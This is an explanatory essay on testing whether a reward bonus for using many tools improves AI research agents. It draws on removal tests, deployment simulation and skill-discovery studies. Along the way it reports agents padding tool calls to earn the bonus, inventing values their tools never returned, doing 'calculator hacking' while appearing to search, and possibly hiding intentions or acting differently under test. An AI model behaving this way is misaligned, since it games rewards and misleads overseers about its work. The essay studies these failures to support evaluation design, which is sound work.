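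An agent can also recover from a corrupted result. Suppose the designer changes the export figure that web search returns, and the assistant later opens a page with the right one. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that two runs can contain the same error and end the same way even though only one showed the agent the correct information. Extra calls don't prove recovery either, according to *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), because an agent may repeat the same calculation or return to the same bad source. The designer should therefore record what the assistant could have learned after the corruption and which figure it finally used. Running the same question without the corruption gives a baseline, as in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026).

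In all these tests, the designer should grade the final answer rather than rely on the agent's description of what it did. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studies agents that state values their tools never returned. An assistant whose translation tool returns a blank might invent a translation and cite the tool as its source.

### From a raw count to a contributing count

Suppose the trained research assistant answers 1,000 test questions and gets 80% right, using an average of six distinct tools per answer. It uses all eight tools at some point, so its raw count is eight. The designer then blanks one tool at a time and lets the assistant continue, so that it can try another tool.

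| Tool with blank results | Answers that normally use it | Correct answers with it blanked |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 100% | 41% |
| News search | 90% | 80% |
| Web page reader | 80% | 62% |
| PDF reader | 70% | 79% |
| Calculator | 70% | 79% |
| Python interpreter | 60% | 80% |
| Translator | 70% | 80% |
| Citation finder | 60% | 80% |

Some of these differences could be due to chance. Suppose running the unchanged assistant twice gives a different result on about 100 of the 1,000 questions. The difference in success between the two runs then has a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so a drop of less than two points is weak evidence of a contribution. Only the drops for web search and the web page reader are clearly larger than that, so the contributing count is two.

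That count is too low because redundant tools can substitute for each other, as the calculator and Python do here. Blanking both at once lowers success to 66%, so the assistant needs one of them and the count rises to three. If blanking both news search and web search leaves success at 41%, the same as blanking web search alone, then news search adds nothing, even as a backup.

With eight tools there are 28 pairs, and the designer can reasonably test all of them or only the pairs that overlap. Including larger groups quickly adds many more tests, since there are 255 possible combinations of one or more tools. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) notes that even if a task becomes impossible without a group of tools, some tools in that group may be unnecessary.

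The same paper identifies critical tools as those that successful runs have in common. In 94.1% of the cases checked, removing a single tool chosen this way left no tool that could do the task. This method would quickly produce a shortlist of critical tools for an ordinary agent, but it would work badly for one trained with a breadth bonus, because padding would also appear in nearly every successful run.

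Removal tests also miss tools that matter only in rare cases. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 questions depend on a figure that appears only in a PDF. The assistant gets 24 of them right with the PDF reader and 14 without it, a large difference on those questions but only one percentage point overall. The designer can find this difference by testing those 30 separately, as long as they choose the questions by source type and not by where success fell. Including the PDF reader brings the number of contributing tools to four.

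Blanking the translator may barely lower overall success even if some questions depend on it. If the translator is essential for one question in a hundred, and the assistant gets 80% of those right with it and none without, blanking it lowers overall success by 0.8 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, the designer would need roughly 13,000 questions, each run with and without the translator. A dozen questions about foreign documents would probably be enough to detect the effect.

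A tool that improves some answers can still be used for padding. The assistant opens a PDF in 70% of its answers but needs one for only 3% of the questions, so most of those calls are unnecessary but still earn the bonus. To measure this padding, the designer has to repeat the blanking test on individual calls or groups of similar questions.

### Retraining without the bonus

Removal tests show which tools the finished assistant relies on, but not whether the bonus taught it to use them. To find that out, the designer needs to train a second assistant without the bonus, using the same starting model, questions and number of training steps. If the second assistant succeeds just as often with two or three tools per answer, the bonus added tool calls but no benefit on these questions. If it never learns to open PDFs and fails the questions that need them, the bonus was useful. Training runs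 vary by chance, so comparing a single run of each kind may be misleading.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for a tool-use bonus, which added 0.1 to the reward for a correct answer if the model had called the tool. Qwen2.5-VL, which had not practised with the tool before, called it much more often with the bonus than without, both on questions it got wrong without the tool and on questions it could already answer. The tool therefore corrected more wrong answers but also spoiled more correct ones, and there was little sign that the model had become better at using it on hard questions. The bonus made much less difference to Qwen3-VL.

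They also trained both models without any tool. Tested without tools, these versions scored 64.4% and 67.8%, compared with 63.6% and 68.1% for the versions trained with one. In these experiments, practising with the tool did little to improve the models' other abilities. *Diversity Over Frequency* found a small benefit from early practice, but on different questions and with a model that had already learned to use its tool.

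### Simulating deployment

Test questions may differ from what users ask, and an agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) described a way to reduce both problems. Williams and colleagues set out the method in five steps:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the previous model. Keep each one up to a particular user message and delete everything after it.
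2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Write fixed grading instructions for each kind, and use them to estimate how often it will occur after release.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations and compare the rates.

When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and nearly all of those from traditional evaluations.

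The audit would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release. In this behaviour, the model does sums in the browser while appearing to search. The researchers ran this analysis after the release, and they call it limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. Its frequency was harder to predict. GPT-5.4's observed rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 turns, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's observed rate of 11.0 would have been closer. Across all the behaviours and models, the median error was much smaller, at a factor of 1.5.

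To find the reason, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. Any remaining difference from its real behaviour had to come mainly from the test environment, not from changes in what users asked. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live system, and they have since fixed the software.

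The environment matters even more for agents, because web pages and files change between the original conversation and the replay. In a separate experiment with coding agents, OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools. It gave this model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to outside services. A second model, asked to tell real runs from simulated ones, mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, it made this mistake 11.6% of the time.

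### How many turns to check

If a behaviour occurs at rate $r$ and the turns are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ turns is

$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

At calculator hacking's observed rate, 10,000 real turns would have about a 97% chance of containing at least one case. At the forecast rate, 10,000 simulated turns would have about a 16% chance. For a 95% chance of seeing a case, the designer would need about 8,500 turns at the observed rate and 176,000 at the forecast rate. An unrealistic simulation can therefore greatly increase the sample needed.

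An audit may not detect a new kind of behaviour from a single case. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit will detect any behaviour that occurs at least ten times. With about 700,000 turns, they could then expect to catch behaviours that occur more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 turns. The observed rate of calculator hacking was well above this threshold, but the forecast rate was below it.

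If the research assistant pads most of its answers, replaying a few dozen conversations will be enough to detect it. Larger samples are needed to find rarer habits, such as using web search for simple arithmetic to earn another bonus.

### What judges and reasoning traces can show

Reading thousands of calls by hand takes too long, so a designer will probably want a language model to judge them. If the judge is used only for auditing, and not as a training reward, the agent hasn't learned to satisfy it. But the judge can still label a call necessary when it is only plausible.

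Guo and colleagues had a judge label tool calls as genuine contributions if the tool gave new and correct information that the model then used. The same model without tools solved 59.7% of the problems where calls received this label for DeepEyesV2, and 79.4% for Thyme. The judge may have described those runs correctly, since a model can use a tool's result on a problem it could have solved alone. But the judge couldn't tell from one run what would have happened without the call.

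A removal test has the opposite weakness, because it can show that having a tool made a difference without showing why. Ma, Zhang and colleagues collected 269 answers that were wrong without the cropping tool and correct once the model called it. Two PhD students and a language model checked whether each crop made sense. They approved 93.0% of Qwen3-VL's calls but only 63.4% of Qwen2.5-VL's. The rejected calls may have helped through an accidental effect on the model, so it's worth using a judge and a removal test together.

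Many models also write out their reasoning before they call a tool. If the research assistant writes that it will open a PDF to raise its tool count, the designer has strong evidence of padding. A statement that it wants to verify a figure is much weaker evidence that the call is genuine, because the stated reason may not be what led to the call. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may leave out reasoning steps or learn to hide their intentions.

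They also measured how much the reasoning helped their graders. Using public conversations, they estimated the rates of several kinds of misbehaviour, including lying about tools. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.5 when the graders could read the reasoning and 3.1 when they couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

A model's internal activations may give better evidence of why it calls a tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) traces the decision to a pattern of activity. It finds that the instructions and formatting around a request already push the model towards calling a tool, and that the content of the request can suppress this tendency. A needless call might therefore come from the designer's wording of the prompt, even if the model's written reasoning gives a sensible purpose for it. A designer who can't inspect the activations could reword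 the instructions and see whether the needless calls continue.

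## Whether diversity helps on new tasks

Removal tests can show that the research assistant needs its tools for questions like those it trained on. A designer who pays for breadth usually hopes that the assistant will also cope better with tasks it has never seen. The evidence for that hope comes from experiments on three different kinds of variety:

- varied training tasks, such as questions about law and medicine as well as trade
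- a varied set of learned behaviours, such as several ways of finding an export figure
- the use of many skills within an episode, such as calling six tools for one answer

An assistant can train on varied tasks, know varied ways to do a task, or use many skills in one episode without doing the other two. It could train on questions from fifty fields and answer them all with web search, or know five ways to find a figure and use only one at a time. A breadth bonus counted within an episode rewards only the use of many skills in that episode. Evidence that varied tasks or varied behaviours help therefore doesn't show that the bonus will.

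### Why several solutions can survive a change

An agent that knows only the shortest path through a forest fails when something blocks that path, but an agent that also remembers a longer one can switch. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, use this example to introduce SMERL, which learns several solutions to one task in one environment. They first train an ordinary agent and treat its best return as the optimum, $R^*$. They then train a policy that receives a code $z$, as in DIAYN, with the reward

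$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[R \ge R^* - \varepsilon]\,\big(\ln q(z \mid s) - \ln p(z)\big)$$

Here $R$ is the return for the whole episode, and the last bracket is DIAYN's reward for being recognisable. A policy gets that reward only if its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. In a changed environment, the agent runs each of its policies for one episode and keeps the one with the highest return.

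Kumar and colleagues prove that, given enough codes, this works when the best policy for the changed environment is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in the original one and produces the same trajectories in both. Suppose the agent loses one point per step, the shortest path takes 10 steps and a detour takes 12. With $\varepsilon$ at 2, the agent can earn the diversity reward for learning the detour, but it couldn't if the only detour took 20 steps. The designer therefore has to guess how much reward the agent will lose to the change before seeing it.

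The experiments used three simulated robots. HalfCheetah had to reach a location, while a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper had to move at a set speed. After training in an unchanged environment, the robots faced an obstacle, a brief force on one joint, or temporary motor failure. SMERL, with five policies, matched or outperformed an ordinary agent in every type of test.

SMERL also did as well as or better than five ordinary policies. This comparison is more useful because five policies give an agent five attempts even if nobody has trained them to differ, and in nearly all the tests this alone beat having one policy. SMERL's further advantage is evidence that different solutions help. Adding DIAYN's reward without the threshold mostly did worse than SMERL or about as well, although it did better when the walker's motors failed. When the changes were large, every method failed in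 most of the tests.

The returns for HalfCheetah under different forces show when the alternatives helped. They are negative, so a value closer to zero is better.

| Force on the joint | Policy with the best return in training | Best of the five policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −72.3 | −72.3 |
| 100 | −83.8 | −83.8 |
| 300 | −424.1 | −222.7 |
| 500 | −669.5 | −283.7 |
| 700 | −913.9 | −769.7 |
| 900 | −1,282.5 | −1,238.3 |

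The alternative policies made no difference under a weak force and very little under the strongest, but they helped a lot at forces in between. At a force of 500, the policy that did best had the worst return in training, −133.1, so keeping only the best policy from training would have discarded it. Picking the highest of five noisy results exaggerates the benefit somewhat, but probably not enough to explain a gap of nearly 400.

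SMERL needs a score for each trial in the new environment. A robot can try five ways of running and measure how far each one takes it, but the research assistant rarely finds out whether its answer was right. It would need some other way to choose among its methods, such as checking whether two independent sources agree. SMERL also keeps the same code for a whole episode, so its results support having alternatives in reserve but don't show that an agent should use all of them on every task.

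### What mutual information can guarantee for later tasks

SMERL learns its alternatives for a known task, whereas DIAYN and similar methods learn skills before anyone has chosen a task. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) study what such skills can guarantee. Eysenbach also led the work on DIAYN.

One can describe a policy by the share of its time it spends in each state, with later time discounted. In a world with three states, this gives three numbers that add up to 1, which can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The points that policies can reach form a shape with flat sides and corners. If a task gives each state a reward, a policy's average reward is the average of those rewards weighted by its time shares, so at least one corner always has the highest average reward. Conversely, every corner is best for some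 task.

Mutual information is the average distance, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, between each skill's point and the average point of all the skills:

$$I(S;Z) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\rho(s \mid z)\,\|\,\rho(s)\big)\right]$$

Maximising it gives weight only to the points furthest from the average, which are corners. Every skill learned this way is therefore optimal for some task, but that task might not be a useful one, such as keeping one knee bent at three degrees.

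The skills can't cover every task. Except in specially symmetrical cases, maximising mutual information produces at most as many distinct skills as there are states. All the skills must be equally far from the average point, so each new skill adds an equation that this point must satisfy. With $|S|$ states, there are $|S|$ unknowns, namely the point's $|S|-1$ free coordinates and the common distance, so $|S|$ skills are enough to determine both the point and the distance.

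There can be as many as $|A|^{|S|}$ corners, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With ten states and four actions, there could be more than a million corners, but the method would find at most ten of them. In one of the paper's three-state examples, it finds only two, and adding more codes then produces copies of existing skills. An agent that simply picks its best skill for each new task will often have no optimal skill to pick.

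Eysenbach and colleagues do prove that the skills provide a good starting point. Suppose an agent starts from a state distribution $\rho$ and someone then chooses a reward $r$. The agent moves to a new distribution $\rho'$, and its total loss is

$$\min_{\rho'}\left[\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho'}[r] + D_{\text{KL}}(\rho'\,\|\,\rho)\right]$$

The first two terms together give the reward the agent loses by not following the best policy, and the last is the penalty for moving away from the starting distribution. The starting distribution with the smallest worst-case loss is the average distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information. The agent can start from this average by drawing a skill at random and following it. Pushing the skills apart moves their average to a central point, much as a town might place a fire station to shorten the longest journey.

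This guarantee assumes that the agent can change its state distribution directly in one ideal step. A real agent changes the parameters of a network and has to explore to find out which states the new policy will visit. The guarantee also concerns the worst possible task, so a designer who knows roughly what the later tasks will be may do better with another starting point.

### How skill discovery ranked on later tasks

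The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, released in 2021, tests how well such preparation works. An agent practises for two million steps without a task reward and then has 100,000 steps to learn each of 12 tasks. The tasks use a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. In the first results, methods that learned distinct skills generally did worse than methods that only rewarded exploration.

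In *AMPED*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) reran several methods ten times each and added their own, which rewards an agent both for reaching unfamiliar states and for making its skills distinct. These two aims conflicted in almost every training sample for a walker and a four-legged robot, and in about 78% of samples for an arm. When that happens, AMPED removes the part of one update that works against the other.

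The table shows each robot's total return across the four tasks. DDPG is the learning algorithm that the other methods build on, used here without an extra reward for exploration or skills.

| Method | What it rewards before the task | Walker | Four-legged robot | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMPED | Exploration and distinct skills | 3,036 | 2,824 | 555 |
| APT | Exploration | 3,112 | 2,767 | 483 |
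| BeCL | Distinct skills | 2,831 | 2,337 | 527 |
| DDPG | Nothing extra | 2,499 | 1,308 | 436 |
| DIAYN | Distinct skills | 1,662 | 2,001 | 76 |

DIAYN helped the four-legged robot, but the other two robots did worse with it than with DDPG, which had no pretraining. Learning distinct skills first can therefore hurt performance on new tasks. BeCL, a newer method that also rewards distinct skills, did much better, so the earlier ranking doesn't show that all such rewards are harmful.

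Still, APT has no skill codes and came within 1% of AMPED's total return. AMPED's lead over APT was 9.7% on the measure Cho and colleagues prefer, which compares each score with an expert's and averages the middle half. Removing one of AMPED's exploration rewards reduced returns by 21.1% for the walker and 16.2% for the four-legged robot, while removing its diversity reward reduced them by only 5.7% and 2.4%. The arm's returns, however, fell by 16.5% without the diversity reward and hardly changed without the exploration reward.

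METRA, which taught robots to cover a lot of ground, did worse than DDPG on all three robots in the same study. Cho and colleagues had to write their own version of METRA for this benchmark, and its designers had intended it for harder problems, such as learning from camera images. METRA's skills may still be useful, but the result shows that covering a lot of ground in one setting doesn't guarantee learning new tasks quickly in another.

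### More skills were not always better

Cho and colleagues also varied the number of skills while keeping the rest of AMPED the same. These returns come from a version that learns which skill to use at each step.

| Number of skills | Walker | Four-legged robot | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,891 | 2,066 | 555 |
| 16 | 3,021 | 3,010 | 581 |
| 32 | 3,038 | 1,623 | 506 |

Going from 16 to 32 skills barely helped the walker and cut the four-legged robot's return by 46%. The figures for 16 skills average ten runs and the others only three, so the small differences may be due to chance. The four-legged robot's drop was large and appeared in all four of its tasks, so it probably wasn't due to chance.

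Cho and colleagues suggest that a few skills may already cover an environment, so more skills would add little. They also note that AMPED maximises only an approximation of mutual information, so adding codes may not add variety. Practice time could matter too, because when skills share two million steps, each of 16 skills gets about 125,000 steps and each of 32 gets half as many. Giving every skill the same amount of practice would show whether the larger set was worse in itself or just less well trained. The limit that Eysenbach and colleagues found is unlikely to be the reason, because a simulated robot has far more than 32 states.

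Some skills that are counted as different may also be effectively copies. Running north and running east, for example, are the same movement turned by 90 degrees. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, argue that agents waste practice on such variants and generalise less well as a result. Their method builds the symmetry into the policy, so that rotating a skill's code rotates the behaviour. They prove that when the environment is symmetrical, at least one of the best solutions has this form, so the restriction does not lower the best achievable performance. In their movement tests, the agent explored more widely and learned later tasks more efficiently than with a strong existing method.

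A robot could learn to run in eight directions by learning eight separate movements or one movement that it can turn. Counting directions would give eight skills in either case, but the robot with one adaptable movement might cope better with a ninth direction. A reward based on the number of skills would not reflect that advantage.

### Training on varied tasks

Training on varied tasks has a longer record of helping agents with new ones. In 2019, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels. Agents that trained on few levels did well on those levels and badly on new ones. Training on more levels narrowed the gap. The new levels came from the same games, so this is evidence only about new versions of a familiar task.

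In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) vary the environments in which language models learn to use tools. Each environment is a working program, such as one for booking travel, with its own database and tools. They built 85 environments with 842 tools in total, and trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, first on worked examples and then with rewards. They also trained the models on random selections of 50 and 75 environments.

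As the number of environments grew, all three models improved on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which measures how well a model calls tools over a conversation. The gain from 50 to 75 environments was larger than the gain from 75 to 85, which Xu and colleagues interpret as diminishing returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second added ten, so the comparison doesn't show that each new environment helped less.

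It is also unclear how much of the gain came from variety. Smaller sets of environments may have contained fewer tasks, and more practice could improve a model even if the tasks were all alike. A test of variety alone would need to keep the number of tasks fixed and change only the number of environments.

A comparison with models from two other projects shows that the number of environments can't be the whole explanation. The scores are for the four-billion-parameter model, averaged over four sets of tests.

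| Source of training | Environments | Tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | – | 24.1 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 25.5 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 29.6 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 30.8 |

The project with the most environments produced the smallest improvement, which suggests that a designer can't judge a training set by counting its environments. The table doesn't show that fewer environments are better, because the projects also differed in how they built their environments, wrote their tasks and trained their models.

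The benefit was also uneven. Training with EnvFactory lowered all three models' scores on customer service tasks for a telecoms company. The largest model's score on these tasks fell from 21.9 to 13.2, even though its average score rose.

The reward in *EnvFactory* depends on whether the model's calls match a reference solution and whether the database ends in the right state, and it penalizes unnecessarily long sequences of calls. If varied environments caused the improvement, they did so without a reward for using more tools.

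*Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) mixes more varied kinds of work. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter language model, to repair code, operate a computer through typed commands and do office work in a single training run. They also trained a specialist model for each kind of work. With the same total number of updates, the model trained on the mixture had a higher average success rate than the specialists. The tests covered the kinds of work in the mixture, so this result supports mixed training as an efficient way to learn several known kinds of task.

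The first stage of training did not include adding whole features to existing software, so results on that work show how well the model transferred. On a benchmark of this work, the share of tests that the model's code passed fell from 37.9% to 28.6%. The share of features it completed rose from 3% to 6%, but it completed so few that the rise could easily be chance. Over the same period, its score on one benchmark of office work rose from 12.0% to 51.3%.

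Zhang and colleagues then added feature development to the training mixture, along with more tasks of the other kinds. The share of tests passed recovered to 39.9%, and the share of completed features stayed at 6%. Training on the other three kinds of work had not reliably prepared the model for feature development, even though it also involved writing code. A designer who knows which tasks are coming would probably do better to include them in training than to rely on variety in other tasks.

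### Using many skills within an episode

ParaManager's scores on tasks outside its training set don't isolate the effect of a breadth bonus, because its diversity reward also gave credit for parallel calls.

*Diversity Over Frequency* offers indirect evidence from a model with a single tool. Training with its tool-use bonus lowered accuracy on a separate depth-perception benchmark more than training on correctness alone did. This result gives no reason to expect that rewarding tool calls will by itself help on other tasks.

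Cho and colleagues' robot experiments give more direct evidence about switching between skills. After AMPED had learned its 16 skills, the robots used them on four of the later tasks, either changing to a random skill every 50 steps, learning which skill to select at each step, or keeping a single skill throughout. For the single skills, the table gives both the average result and the best skill's result.

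| Task | Random switching | Learned selection | One skill, average | One skill, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, flip | 686 | 674 | 719 | 913 |
| Walker, run | 517 | 467 | 503 | 603 |
| Four-legged robot, stand | 816 | 906 | 911 | 959 |
| Four-legged robot, walk | 816 | 890 | 837 | 912 |

Keeping one skill did better on average than random switching in three of the four tasks, and the best single skill beat both random switching and the learned selector in all four. Cho and colleagues attribute the selector's weakness to how it learns, probably because rewards are sparse. They also note that a single skill benefits from receiving all the updates. Better selection might therefore make switching more useful.

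Choosing the best skill after seeing the results makes it look better than it is, and trying all 16 takes 16 times as much practice on the new task as trying one. Even so, the varied set was useful here mainly because it contained one good starting point. Near the end of training, the selector was using only about three or four of the 16 skills per task, and a bonus for using more would have discouraged this.

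The answer could be different for agents that use tools. A robot can often complete a running task with one kind of movement, but the research assistant can't look up a figure with a calculator or reliably do long division with a search engine. Many questions require several tools, and an assistant that never learned to combine tools would fail on new questions that require it. But the reward for correct answers already favours combining tools when a training question requires it, so the case for an additional bonus depends on whether future questions will require combinations that the training questions don't.

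### Whether a diversity measure predicts transfer

If a measure of diversity predicted how well agents handled new tasks, a designer could use it to choose between them without running those tasks. Cho and colleagues prove a limited result of this kind. They measure the distance between two behaviours by how much their distributions over states differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they share no states. Let $\delta$ be the smallest distance between any two skills, let $\varepsilon$ now be the distance from the behaviour that a new task needs to the nearest skill, and let $\Delta = \delta - 2\varepsilon$. If $\Delta$ is positive, the agent can identify the nearest skill with an error probability of at most $\eta$ from

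$$n \ge \frac{2}{\Delta^2}\left(|S| \ln 2 + \ln H - \ln \eta\right)$$

examples of the behaviour it needs, where $H$ is the length of an episode. With ten states, 200 steps per episode and a 5% chance of error, this is about 120 examples if $\Delta$ is 0.5 and about 490 if it is 0.25. Skills that are further apart are easier to tell apart, so the agent needs fewer examples to choose between them.

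The theorem is about choosing the nearest skill, which may still perform badly on the new task. Eight static poses that share no states have the largest possible $\delta$, which is 1. But if the new task is to run, the robot must pass through states that none of the poses include, so $\varepsilon$ is also close to 1. $\Delta$ is then negative and the guarantee doesn't apply. The agent also needs examples of the behaviour it has yet to learn, and these often aren't available for a real new task.

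Cho and colleagues' results allow a rough test of two diversity measures. In a simple maze, they estimated the mutual information between each method's skills and the states visited. They also estimated the entropy of those states, which is higher when the agent spreads its time more evenly over the maze. The table compares these estimates with how the same five methods ranked on the robot benchmark. CIC and ComSD also combine skill codes with exploration.

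| Method | Mutual information in the maze | State entropy in the maze | Order by total return on robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMPED | High | High | 1 |
| CIC | Lower | High | 2 |
| BeCL | High | Lower | 3 |
| ComSD | Lower | High | 4 |
| DIAYN | High | Lower | 5 |

Methods with high mutual information finished first, third and last, so that measure predicted very little. High state entropy was a slightly better predictor, as methods with it finished first, second and fourth. This is weak evidence, because there are only five methods and the skills in the maze were not the ones the robots used. A fair test would measure the diversity of each robot's own skills before the new tasks, in many training runs of each method. Without many runs per method, differences between methods could hide any relation between diversity and success within a method.

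### Why a good predictor can make a bad reward

Even if such a test found that more varied agents handle new tasks better, the variety might not be the cause. A capable research assistant uses a PDF reader and a translator because it is able to get useful results from them. The same capability helps it answer more new questions.

A made-up group of 100 assistants shows how strong this effect can be. Half are strong and answer 80% of new questions correctly, while the other half are weak and answer 50% correctly. The number of tools they use does not affect these rates.

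| | At least four tools per answer | Fewer than four tools |
|---|---|---|
| Strong assistants | 40 | 10 |
| Weak assistants | 10 | 40 |
| Average success on new questions | 74% | 56% |

The varied assistants do 18 percentage points better, although variety contributes nothing. If the weak assistants learn to earn a breadth bonus by making trivial calls, all 100 will use at least four tools, but the average will stay at 65%. A designer who saw only the averages might have expected the bonus to bring every assistant up to 74%. The number of tools will also no longer separate strong assistants from weak ones.

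Before the bonus, an assistant had little reason to open a PDF unless it could do something with the contents, so the number of tools it called was a sign of ability. The bonus gives every assistant a reason to open PDFs, whether or not it can use them, so the number is no longer a useful predictor of performance on new tasks. This can happen even if the ability to use many tools does help on those tasks.

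An assistant that has to open thousands of PDFs may eventually learn to read them well, which is the best argument for a bonus early in training. The evidence so far is not encouraging, since Ma, Zhang and colleagues' tool-use bonus did little to make Qwen2.5-VL better at using its cropping tool on hard questions.

Confounding can also make variety look harmful. Hard questions tend to need more tools and to have lower success rates. If a designer compares one assistant's answers across different questions, the answers that used the most tools may be wrong most often, even if every tool call helped. Comparing several attempts at the same question removes much of this problem.

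### An experiment that could separate cause from correlation

To find out whether breadth causes better performance on new tasks, a designer has to change only the reward and let chance decide which agent gets which. Four rewards would separate the main explanations:

| Reward during training | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | How well agents transfer without a bonus |
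| Correct answers and a bonus per call, whichever tool it uses | Whether making more calls is enough |
| Correct answers and a bonus per distinct tool | Whether rewarding variety adds anything |
| Correct answers and a bonus per distinct tool that contributed | Whether only useful variety helps |

The designer should set the per-call bonus so that agents that receive it make about as many calls as agents rewarded for using distinct tools. Otherwise, extra computation could explain a difference between the two groups. Every agent also needs the same number of attempts at each test question, for the same reason that Kumar and colleagues compared SMERL with five ordinary policies.

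Repeating the experiment with two sets of training tasks would also test the effect of varied training. Both sets should have the same number of tasks, of similar difficulty, but one should come from five environments and the other from fifty. If the bonus helps only with the five-environment set, a designer could get the same benefit by varying the tasks, without giving the agent a reason to pad its answers.

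The designer should choose the test tasks before training begins. Some should use tools that the agents have never seen, and others should be familiar questions with the usual tool not working. A broken tool is the closest equivalent of a blocked path, so an alternative method is most likely to be useful there. The designer should compare the agents by their success on these tasks, since agents rewarded for using many tools will use more of them.

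If agents trained with a breadth bonus do better on new tasks, a further test could show why. The designer would limit every agent to two distinct tools per answer, on questions that need no more than two. If the advantage remains, it comes from what the agents learned in training, not from using many tools at once. The designer could then remove the bonus after training, or reward variety across episodes instead.

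The experiment would need many training runs, because differences between runs can easily hide a small effect. If success on new tasks varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of three percentage points, a designer needs about 17 runs per reward to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a six-point improvement would take about five runs per reward. Testing four rewards on two sets of tasks, with 17 runs for each combination, takes 136 runs. A designer who can't run that many could begin by comparing the bonus per call with the bonus per distinct tool on one set of tasks, which takes 34 runs and directly tests whether variety matters beyond extra calls.
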